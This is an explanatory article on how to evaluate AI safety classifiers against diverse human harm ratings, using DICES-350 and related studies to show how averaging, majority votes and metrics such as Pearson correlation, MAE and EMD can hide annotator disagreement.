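# Measuring whether a safety classifier preserves the diversity of human opinion: Pearson correlation, mean absolute error and Earth Mover's Distance

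## Safety classifiers and the people whose ratings they are tested against

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how harmful a piece of text is. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to check what users write and what the chatbot replies. Researchers often test a classifier by comparing its estimates with ratings from people, called annotators or raters. Raters often disagree about whether the same text is harmful, and a classifier can closely match their average opinion without reflecting any of that disagreement.

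*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures to compare predicted ratings with human ones. Pearson correlation shows whether predictions rise and fall with the human ratings. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between prediction and rating, in points on the rating scale. Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the smallest average distance the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of human ratings.

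### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's free moderation service is a typical classifier. A developer sends it text or an image, and it returns a yes-or-no flag, a list of harm categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Each score represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, so developers still have to decide how high a score is too high.

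The usual answer is a cutoff. In the guardrails platform that *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes, the model's first output word is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the software converts the model's raw scores for the two words, z, into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If "unsafe" has a raw score one point above "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.73. A developer with a cutoff of 0.5 would treat the text as unsafe, while one with a cutoff of 0.8 would let it through. Lowering the cutoff catches more borderline harm but also raises more false alarms.

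Some systems handle prompts with intermediate scores separately. One set-up in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a classifier named Jev, sent prompts that scored below 0.3 straight to the chatbot and blocked those that scored 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the chatbot wrote a reply, which the user saw only if Jev scored it below 0.5. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers Bangla-language prompts, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43. It sends any remaining prompt to review if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less. Its developers chose these values on held-out data to balance missed harm against false alarms.

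Here, the model's uncertainty about which label fits a text triggers a review. This uncertainty may not match disagreement among people, since a model can be confident about a text even when readers disagree about it, or uncertain when they all agree.

### One score, a distribution, or a rating for each person

Suppose four annotators, A to D, rate four items on a scale where 1 means not harmful, 2 means unsure and 3 means harmful.

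| Item | A | B | C | D | Mean | Share of 1s / 2s / 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 50% / 0% / 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% / 100% / 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Items 2 and 3 have the same mean, although half the annotators find item 2 harmful and nobody is sure that item 3 is harmful.

The form of a classifier's output determines how much of this it can express. Many classifiers give one score per item, such as the ModernBERT model that Xu and colleagues trained to predict each text's mean rating. Its ideal answer is 2 for both item 2 and item 3. A classifier that outputs a distribution for each item could answer "half 1s, half 3s" for item 2. A classifier that predicts each annotator's rating of each item could answer 1 for A and B and 3 for C and D.

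*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that set the two richer kinds of output as separate tasks. One of its data sets contains sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6. For an exchange in which someone answers "hi" with "hi", four annotators gave ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2. Teams had to predict the distribution of ratings in Task A (half 1s, a quarter 2s, a quarter 3s) and each numbered annotator's rating in Task B.

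Predictions for each annotator can be counted into a distribution or averaged into a single score, and some of the competing teams built their distributions this way. Individual predictions cannot be recovered from a distribution or an average. However, predicting each annotator's ratings requires information about that person, such as an identity number, past ratings or demographic details, and this is awkward when the classifier has to predict ratings for annotators whose ratings were not in its training data.

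### DICES-350

For harm, Xu and colleagues took their human ratings from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, released it with a larger set of 990 conversations to record how views of safety vary from person to person. The conversations are adversarial, because people were instructed to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer within five turns. Annotators then judged the chatbot's last reply. In-house experts rated more than 40% of the conversations as benign, but the set probably still contains far more contested material than ordinary chatbot traffic, so the amount of disagreement in it is a poor estimate of how much people would disagree about everyday conversations.

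DICES-350 is especially valuable because it has many ratings of each conversation. Its 123 raters, all in the United States, each rated all 350 conversations, for a total of 43,050 ratings. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, which is too few to show how opinions of it are distributed.

Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 annotators, split equally among twelve groups that crossed three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). The final pool of 123 was less even, with 56 annotators from Generation Z and only 31 from Generation X or older. It also included 16 multiracial annotators, a category outside the original plan. The pool is varied but is not a representative sample of Americans.

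Each annotator answered 16 questions about a conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. Aroyo and colleagues combined each annotator's answers into one overall rating, which was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe only if every answer was "no". Two annotators can therefore give the same unsafe rating for quite different reasons.

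Xu and colleagues use a three-point version of the scale, in which 1 means not harmful, 2 unsure and 3 harmful. Placing "unsure" at the midpoint is a choice, since a person who cannot decide does not necessarily think the harm is moderate. This choice affects MAE and EMD, which both measure distances along the scale, but the effect is smaller than it could be because annotators seldom chose "unsure". In the overall ratings that Aroyo and colleagues analysed, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Divided opinion in DICES therefore tends to look like item 2 in the table, and items like item 3 would be rare.

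Aroyo and colleagues also flagged 19 of the 123 annotators as unreliable. Some had worked suspiciously fast (the median time was 120 seconds per conversation), and others had given every conversation the same label. Without them, 104 annotators and 36,400 ratings remain. Xu and colleagues count 43,050 ratings, including 6,650 from the flagged annotators, which add noise to the human side of any comparison.

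Krippendorff's alpha measures how far annotators agree. It is one minus the ratio of their actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned at random, so it is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Xu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.241 for the DICES ratings, the lowest of their five data sets, which means that the annotators disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance. The ratings of a single conversation had a standard deviation of 0.715 on average, compared with a maximum of about 1 on a three-point scale, which occurs when ratings are split evenly between 1s and 3s.

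Alpha needs careful reading because its value depends on how one counts disagreement. For the four invented items, it is 0.76 if any two different ratings count as equally far apart, and 0.58 if the distance between ratings is squared, so that a 1 and a 3 count as four times as far apart as a 1 and a 2. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) computed alpha for groups within the 104 reliable annotators, treating all differences alike, and got values around 0.2. Other measures of agreement were much higher on the same data. They suspect that alpha may overcorrect when one answer is much more common than another, as "safe" is here, and they point out that researchers have no settled way of interpreting it. A low alpha shows that people gave different ratings, but not whether they held different views or were careless.

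### Disagreement as information and as error

Annotation projects have traditionally handled disagreement by taking a majority vote or an average and discarding the rest as noise. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that this practice silences minorities, especially on subjective questions such as toxicity and safety, which have no universal right answer. It criticizes agreement scores like alpha for the same reason, since a project can raise its score by removing the annotators who disagree with the rest, and then mistake the result for better data.

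Their case depends on disagreement following a pattern, and there is evidence that it does. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that a person rates a comment as toxic are 1.64 times higher if they identify as LGBTQ+, with other factors held constant. Averaging ratings over a general crowd would dilute that group's view, and its members may well be the targets of such comments. In DICES-350, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that White men agreed with one another (alpha 0.218) considerably more than Asian women did (0.073).

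In DICES, though, much of the disagreement seems to lie between individuals rather than between the demographic groups a survey can record. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender taken alone, and Xu and colleagues found that demographic details predicted ratings more weakly in DICES than in any of their other data sets. That is no reason to discard the disagreement, but it does make it harder to separate from error. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design needs more work, and Prabhakaran and colleagues say much the same.

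A developer with a fixed written policy needs to know whether a text breaks the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that takes the developer's policy and the content as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Older classifiers are not given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. In OpenAI's example, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating. In one test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as accurate only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. When two annotators disagree about whether a text breaks a policy, either someone has misread the policy or its wording has a gap. The developer will want to fix either problem and has little reason to want a classifier that reproduces the disagreement.

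DICES also contains labels from trust-and-safety experts, the in-house staff who write rating guidelines. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations, which shows how much can depend on whose judgement sets the standard. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote would therefore let through that 30% against their advice. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023) studied these differences in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* and argue against treating expert labels as the truth by default, since experts and the crowd each capture something the other does not. Whether a classifier ought to preserve disagreement depends on what its scores are for. If they are meant to show how people would receive a text, they should reflect the disagreement.

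### Scoring averages and scoring individuals

Anyone who tests a classifier against such ratings must also decide when to average. For an item-level score, the tester averages over annotators first, then compares one predicted value with one human value for each item. For an individual-level score, the tester compares the prediction for each annotator and item with the rating that annotator gave, then averages the results.

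A classifier can have no error at item level and the largest possible error at individual level. Suppose that on item 2 it predicts 3 for A and B, who rated the item 1, and 1 for C and D, who rated it 3. Its average prediction and the human average are both 2, so its item-level error is zero. But its prediction for each person is wrong by two points, the full length of the scale.

Averaging within each item before computing MAE lets errors in opposite directions cancel, so item-level MAE can never exceed individual-level MAE on the same complete set of ratings. Two MAE figures for the same model may therefore not be comparable. Xu and colleagues use individual-level MAE for their main comparison of models. When they compare annotators included in training with new ones, they compute MAE and Pearson correlation on item averages and add EMD to compare the distributions of ratings. Leonardelli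 and colleagues use a different measure for each task on rating scales: EMD for predicted distributions, and normalized absolute distance for predictions for individual annotators, which is MAE as a percentage of the scale's range.

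## How an averaged prediction hides disagreement

A classifier that gives each item one score will tend to give the same score to item 2 of the invented data set, on which raters split evenly, and item 3, which everybody rated "unsure". More data or a larger model would not help, because the shared score is the best possible score under the training objective.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

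Models that predict ratings commonly learn by minimizing the average squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between their predictions and the human ratings. If the model can give only one number for an item, its errors for three possible predictions are as follows.

| Prediction | Average squared error on item 2 (ratings 1, 1, 3, 3) | Average squared error on item 3 (ratings 2, 2, 2, 2) |
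|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best choice is 2 for both items. The mean wins for any other set of ratings too. For an item with ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and mean $\bar{y}$, the average squared error of a single prediction $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-c)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2 + (\bar{y}-c)^2$$

The sum on the right is the variance of the ratings, which does not depend on the prediction $c$. The other term, $(\bar{y}-c)^2$, is zero when $c$ equals the mean. Training therefore cannot remove the error of 1 that comes from the disagreement over item 2, and the model's output does not show that disagreement.

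Even that error disappears when a model learns from mean ratings alone, as the ModernBERT model of Xu and colleagues does.

A developer who relies on such scores cannot treat the two items differently, since any cutoff puts both on the same side. Averages can also rank texts in a questionable order. Suppose 60% of annotators rate a fifth text 1 and 40% rate it 3. Its mean is 1.8, lower than item 3's. With a cutoff of 1.9, the classifier would block item 3, which nobody called harmful, and allow the fifth text, which 40% of annotators called harmful.

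### Majority votes turn a split into certainty

A majority vote discards more information than an average does. If 60 of 100 annotators say a text is harmful, its majority label is "harmful", the same as if all 100 had said so.

Classifiers that learn from labels usually minimize cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If $p$ is the model's probability of "harmful", its loss on the majority label is $-\ln p$, which is smallest at $p = 1$. A model that learns from all 100 answers has a different loss:

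$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is smallest at $p = 0.6$, the true share. An output of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01 on the majority label. On the full set of answers, its loss is 1.85, compared with 0.67 for an output of 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.8, the model trained on the majority label would block the text, while the model trained on the full set of answers would allow it.

Majority voting hides more disagreement when there are more annotators. If 60% of a population would label a text harmful, a majority of three people drawn at random will label it harmful about 65% of the time. With 123 people, the number in DICES-350, this rises to about 99%. A model trained on the majority labels of many such texts would move towards predicting 0.65 with three annotators and 0.99 with 123, although opinion is split 60/40 in both cases.

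In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) looked for this false certainty in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 test posts with disagreement, 405 (42.6%) were boundary cases, in which the annotators split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

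The team trained three versions of BERT, a language model. The first used majority votes as training labels, and the second used soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the team averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

| Result | Majority vote | Soft labels | Separate outputs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
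| Accuracy, all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The best evidence here is the majority-vote model's confidence in its wrong answers. When it misclassified a boundary case, it assigned its answer an average probability of 0.71, although at most one of the three annotators had chosen that answer. Soft labels reduced this overconfidence somewhat.

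The drop in accuracy on disputed posts is harder to interpret, because the correct answer was decided by a vote of three people. Suppose the wider population is split 60/40 between two labels, and a classifier always picks the more popular one. When three annotators split two to one, there is a 40% chance that the two hold the less popular view, so this classifier would score only 60% on disputed posts. Accuracy also depends only on a model's top label, so the soft-label model got no credit for assigning sensible probabilities to the others. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution has to come from changes in annotation, since none of their training methods closed the gap, but accuracy is too crude a measure to establish that.

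The team also checked whether carelessness explained the disagreement. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels for a boundary case, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. This suggests that they had read the same evidence but drawn the line between labels in different places. With three annotators per post, however, the team could not rule out error in any single case.

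### The law of total variance

Averaging removes a definite amount of variation, which the law of total variance measures. Sort a set of ratings into groups. The variance of all the ratings equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group means. In symbols, if $Y$ is a rating and $X$ is the group it belongs to,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid X])$$

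The 16 ratings of the four invented items have a variance of 0.75, which is the sum of the average variance within items and the variance between item means. The ratings of item 2 have a variance of 1 and those of the other items have a variance of 0, so the average within items is 0.25. The item means are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which have a variance of 0.5. A model that correctly predicts every item's mean reproduces the variance between items but loses the variance within them, all of which is disagreement between people about the same text.

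### Why predicting each annotator does not fully solve the problem

A natural remedy is to predict each annotator's rating separately, as Xu and colleagues' model, DEM-MoE, does. It takes in the text and two learned lists of numbers (embeddings), one representing the annotator and the other the annotator's demographic details, and outputs one predicted rating. Such predictions can preserve a split like the one over item 2.

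But the rating term in DEM-MoE's training loss is again squared error, so the best prediction is the mean rating that people with this embedding and these details would give this text. When that information doesn't determine the rating, the prediction falls between the ratings the person might actually give.

Suppose half of a large pool of annotators are strict and half are lenient. On some item, 80% of the strict annotators give a 3 and 20% give a 1, while the shares are reversed among the lenient annotators, so the pool as a whole splits evenly between 1 and 3. A model given only whether each annotator is strict or lenient should predict $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ for every strict annotator and 1.4 for every lenient one.

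The human ratings have a variance of 1. The predictions lie 0.6 above or below the mean of 2, so their variance is 0.36. The missing 0.64 is the variance within each type of annotator, as the law of total variance requires:

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{ratings}} = \underbrace{0.64}_{\text{within types}} + \underbrace{0.36}_{\text{between types}}$$

How much spread survives depends on how well the annotator's type predicts the rating.

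| Share of each type giving its typical rating | Prediction for strict annotators | Prediction for lenient annotators | Standard deviation of predictions | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

We call this shrinking "collapse", meaning that predictions for an item vary less between annotators than the human ratings do. Rounding the predictions to whole ratings does not reliably fix it. Rounding restores the even split in the 80% row, but in the 60% row it turns every prediction into a 2, as if all the annotators were unsure.

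If a model has the lowest possible squared error, the standard deviation of its predictions for an item equals the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two across annotators. In the 80% row, for example, that correlation is 0.6. If predictions correlated at 0.5 with the ratings of a typical DICES conversation, their standard deviation would be about 0.36, half the ratings' 0.715. Real models don't reach the lowest possible error, and their predictions can vary more or less than this. DEM-MoE's loss also includes a penalty that pulls all annotator embeddings towards the same standard distribution, which probably makes annotators look more alike than squared error alone would.

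Collapse also occurs in systems that learned in other ways. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and the twin new questions in 19 preregistered studies. The twins' answers had a lower standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and significantly lower on 140 of them. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the person it imitated (0.252).

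The argument above cannot explain this result, because the data were survey answers, not harm ratings, and the twins were not trained on them with squared error. Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the model's tendency to fall back on its default answers. A tester who finds collapse should not assume that the training loss caused it.

### Models that output a whole distribution

The argument from squared error doesn't apply to a model that predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating. A model that predicts individuals' ratings can also keep the spread of ratings by drawing each one at random from that person's predicted distribution. In the strict-and-lenient example, a strict annotator would get a 3 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2, and the standard deviation of the predictions would return to 1.

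Drawing ratings at random doubles the average squared error, the usual measure, from 0.64 to 1.28, because the drawn rating often differs from the one the person gave. A tester who ranked the two methods by squared error would choose the collapsed predictions.

A model that predicts a full distribution can still get that distribution wrong. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict rating distributions from text alone, using data sets on offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The variance of the predicted distributions correlated only moderately with the variance of the human ratings, with rank correlations between about 0.3 and 0.45. The models predicted too much variance for texts on which people agreed and too little for the most disputed ones.

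To identify texts that divide people into opposing camps, Zhang and Çöltekin defined an opposition index:

$$\text{Index} = 2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three $P$s are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. Item 2 has an index of 1 and item 3 has an index of 0. The models predicted an index of around 0.4 for texts whose true index was close to 1. Such texts were rare in the training data. Each text had about four to eleven annotators, so some of the apparent polarization was probably due to chance. Part of it may have come from differences between annotators that no model could infer from the text.

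Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, studied a related failure in language models that estimate public opinion. In this failure, which they call majority-default collapse, the model puts most of its probability on one answer even though many people chose others. Their main test was GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in 131 countries answered survey questions. In 56.8% of its 28,763 question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. In a subset on health and the environment, the figure was 41.8%. A model that defaults to one answer would misrepresent opinion in a large share of cases. The 60% threshold is generous, though, because it treats a 58% majority as no clear majority.

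Their method has a language model write several viewpoints for each demographic group, predicts a distribution of answers from each viewpoint, and averages the results. They scored it by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and ignores the order of the answers. In one example, where the most popular answer had only 30% support, two existing methods concentrated their predictions on a single answer and had distances of 0.169 and 0.177, against 0.019 for the new method. This example favours the new method, whose typical distances across the whole data set were 0.27 to 0.29.

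In an experiment with one model, using a single viewpoint per demographic group raised the average distance from 0.211 to 0.314. This fits the law of total variance, since people in the same group also disagree, and a single viewpoint leaves out much of that variation.

### Safety classifiers compared with a diverse pool

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) compared working safety classifiers with 637 human raters from 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Their data set, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. The raters scored the images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), both for themselves and for other people. Each pair received about 32 ratings.

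The team ran two automated classifiers on the pairs. LlavaGuard labels an image safe or unsafe. ShieldGemma gives scores between 0 and 1, and the team counted an image as unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5. The team also had majority votes from five raters trained in a safety policy. All three sources labeled 307 of the 450 pairs about bias as safe (68%), compared with 115 of the 300 sexually explicit pairs (38%) and 87 of the 250 violent pairs (35%).

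LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and the policy raters all often missed harm that the diverse raters saw in the bias cases. LlavaGuard and the policy raters missed less in the other two categories, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit images. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that recognizing bias takes more knowledge of culture and context.

The comparison cannot show whether averaging caused these misses. A classifier whose policy barely covers stereotypes would produce the same pattern. The pairs were also unusually contentious, because the team had favoured images on which earlier judgements were split. In addition, the human ratings for each pair were reduced to the most common score, based on the higher of each rater's two answers. About 15 raters per pair, roughly half, gave that score. If 40% of raters found an image very harmful but the most common answer was 0, a classifier that called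 it safe would count as correct.

A simulation in the same study repeatedly drew five ratings of each pair from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then compared the averages. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, each group tended to flag 24 to 28 bias cases that the remaining raters, on average, rated as safe. That is about 6% of the bias cases, and a classifier that learned the average of the wider pool would tend to let them through.

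### When one score is enough

A moderation system must in the end allow or block a text, and for some decisions it needs only one number to compare with a cutoff. Suppose the developer assigns a penalty of 1 for each reader who is shown a text and finds it harmful, and a penalty of 0.3 for each reader who would have seen the text if it is blocked. Blocking then gives the lower total penalty whenever more than 30% of readers would find the text harmful, so that share is all the developer needs to know about the distribution.

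With a yes-or-no question, the share of annotators who say yes determines how much they disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the variance of their answers as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the proportion who say yes. A score of 0.5 can therefore only mean an even split. Zhang and Çöltekin's results partly support this. A model that learned only the share of ratings above the midpoint ranked texts by disagreement almost as well as their best models, with correlations at most 0.05 lower. On the five-point toxicity scale, though, its variance estimates had about twice the error.

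DICES annotators seldom chose "unsure", so their ratings are close to the yes-or-no case, and someone who knows this can infer much of the disagreement from the mean. That inference would fail in data sets where middle ratings are common.

The reply also holds only if the score measures what the decision depends on. On the three-point scale, two "unsure" ratings give the same mean as one "harmful" and one "not harmful". A developer who accepts that equivalence can reasonably treat items 2 and 3 alike, but one who wants to block texts that at least 40% of people call harmful cannot, because that rule blocks item 2 and allows item 3. Training a model to predict the share of "harmful" ratings would solve this with a single score, as long as it was trained on the shares and not on majority votes.

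One average score is not enough when there are more than two possible actions or more than one audience. A platform might allow texts that nearly everyone finds mild, block those that nearly everyone finds harmful, and send divided cases to a reviewer. On a three-point scale, the platform cannot tell from a mean of 2 whether raters are divided over a text or agree that it is unclear. A forum whose members belong mostly to one group in DIVE could not work out that group's view from the average across all raters.

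## Pearson correlation: whether predictions rise and fall with human ratings

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If a classifier predicts $x_i$ for item $i$, and the annotators' mean rating of that item is $y_i$, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages over all items. The top of the fraction is large when the items with above-average predictions also have above-average ratings. The bottom keeps r between -1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

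The four invented items have human means of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Suppose a classifier predicts 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 3. Both sets average 2.

| Item | Prediction minus 2 | Human mean minus 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.5 | -1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 1.5. The squared deviations add up to 1.5 for the predictions and 2 for the human means, so r is $1.5/\sqrt{1.5 \times 2}$, or 0.87.

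### Harsh and timid classifiers can have the same r

Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change r, because the average moves by the same amount and the deviations from it stay the same. Multiplying every prediction by a positive number doesn't change r either, because the number multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

A lenient version of the classifier could move each original prediction halfway to 1, and a harsh version could move it halfway to 3.

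| Item | Human mean | Original | Timid | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| r | | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With a cutoff of 2.2, the original classifier blocks only item 4. The timid one blocks nothing, and the harsh one blocks everything, including item 1, which every annotator rated harmless.

Such errors are common. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared ratings from 33 language-model set-ups with those of people experienced in the relevant occupations. Both rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning acceptable. All 33 set-ups did better than chance at picking which of two answers a worker preferred, a test that, like r, is unaffected by shifting or stretching the scores. But the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0%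 to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

A judge can nearly match the workers' average score and still accept a different share of answers. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but it accepted 17 percentage points more of them than the workers did. Its scores varied less than theirs and bunched near the cutoff.

### Item-level r contains no information about spread

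Item-level r is calculated from each item's average rating, so it doesn't reflect how much the ratings varied, and items 2 and 3 both count as a 2. Predictions are averaged too, so a model that correctly predicts the split in ratings has the same item-level r as one that predicts a 2 for everybody. A tester could check variation separately by correlating each item's predicted variance with its actual variance.

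A model's ratings can correlate well with overall human ratings even when the model can't predict how groups of annotators differ. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had five language models rate the 350 conversations in DICES-350 and compared their scores with the share of 112 annotators who called each conversation unsafe. GPT-4 did best, with an r of 0.61. They then asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups of annotators had rated a conversation as more unsafe. For all three pairs of groups they tried, the correlation between its answers and the real differences was close to zero. The real differences may be small and noisy in this data set, which would make them hard for any model to predict.

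### Constant predictions and the range of items

If a classifier gives every item the same score, r is undefined because every score equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Xu and colleagues list an r of 0 for a baseline that always predicts the mean rating, which is a sensible convention because such a baseline cannot order the items.

Predictions that are almost constant can have a misleadingly high r. A classifier that scores item 4 at 2.01 and the other three at 2 has an r of 0.82, because r doesn't depend on the scale of the differences. Rounding its scores to one decimal place would make them all equal and r undefined.

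The choice of items also affects r. Suppose a classifier's predictions differ from the human means by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the human means have a standard deviation of 0.6, r is about 0.89. On a set of items whose means have a standard deviation of 0.3, r drops to 0.71, even though the errors are no larger.

This matters for DICES-350 because Aroyo and colleagues drew half of its conversations from those previously labelled "unsafe" and half from those labelled "safe". Ordinary chatbot traffic is mostly harmless, so the same classifier would probably have a lower r on it. For the same reason, values of r from different data sets are not directly comparable.

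### Why averaging over annotators raises r

A classifier that correctly predicts the mean rating of each invented item has an r of 1 against the item means, but only 0.82 against the 16 individual ratings. The individual ratings have a total variance of 0.75, and the predictions can account for only the 0.5 that lies between items, so r is the square root of 0.5/0.75.

Real item means also contain some chance variation, because a different group of annotators would have given slightly different ratings. Reliability measures how much of the variation in a set of ratings is free of this. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the reliability of a single measurement as

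$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

For harm ratings, $\tau^2$ is the variance between the items' true means, where an item's true mean is the average rating that the whole population of possible annotators would give it, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between people's ratings of the same item. Because $\sigma^2$ includes sincere disagreement as well as carelessness, "noise" here means any variation that the item does not explain.

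Averaging $n$ ratings divides $\sigma^2$ by $n$ and leaves $\tau^2$ alone. Substituting $\sigma^2/n$ into the definition gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}$$

A predictor that output every item's true mean would have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho_n}$ with the averages of $n$ ratings, which is the highest correlation possible for a predictor given only the item.

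The alpha of 0.241 for the DICES ratings can serve as an estimate of $\rho_1$. For 123 annotators, the formula gives

$$\rho_{123} = \frac{123 \times 0.241}{1 + 122 \times 0.241} = \frac{29.64}{30.40} \approx 0.975$$

| Ratings averaged per item | Reliability | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 123 | 0.975 | 0.99 |

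The same perfect predictor would therefore score 0.99 against the DICES averages and 0.49 against individual ratings. It would score 0.78 against averages of five ratings per item, a typical number for an annotation project, and a tester who expected 1 might wrongly conclude that the classifier was imperfect.

Movva and colleagues report figures we can use to check this theory. The expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate groups of annotators is the square root of the product of those averages' reliabilities.

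| Comparison on DICES-350 | Expected r | Measured r |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator and the average of 112 | 0.48 | 0.51 (median) |
| Average of three annotators and the average of 112 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Averages of two random halves of the annotators | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agreement is close, especially since Movva and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of the ratings and a slightly different set of annotators.

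GPT-4's correlation of 0.61 beat the median annotator's 0.51, but one person's rating is easy to beat because it includes all of that person's individual variation. The average of three people did better than GPT-4, and the ceiling is about 0.99. Rater noise cannot account for the gap between 0.61 and 0.99. Movva and colleagues also found patterns in the disagreements between GPT-4 and the annotators. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators rated unsafe, and in 17 of them the user had asked for advice and received an innocuous reply. GPT-4 was often stricter than the annotators about stereotypes and hateful remarks.

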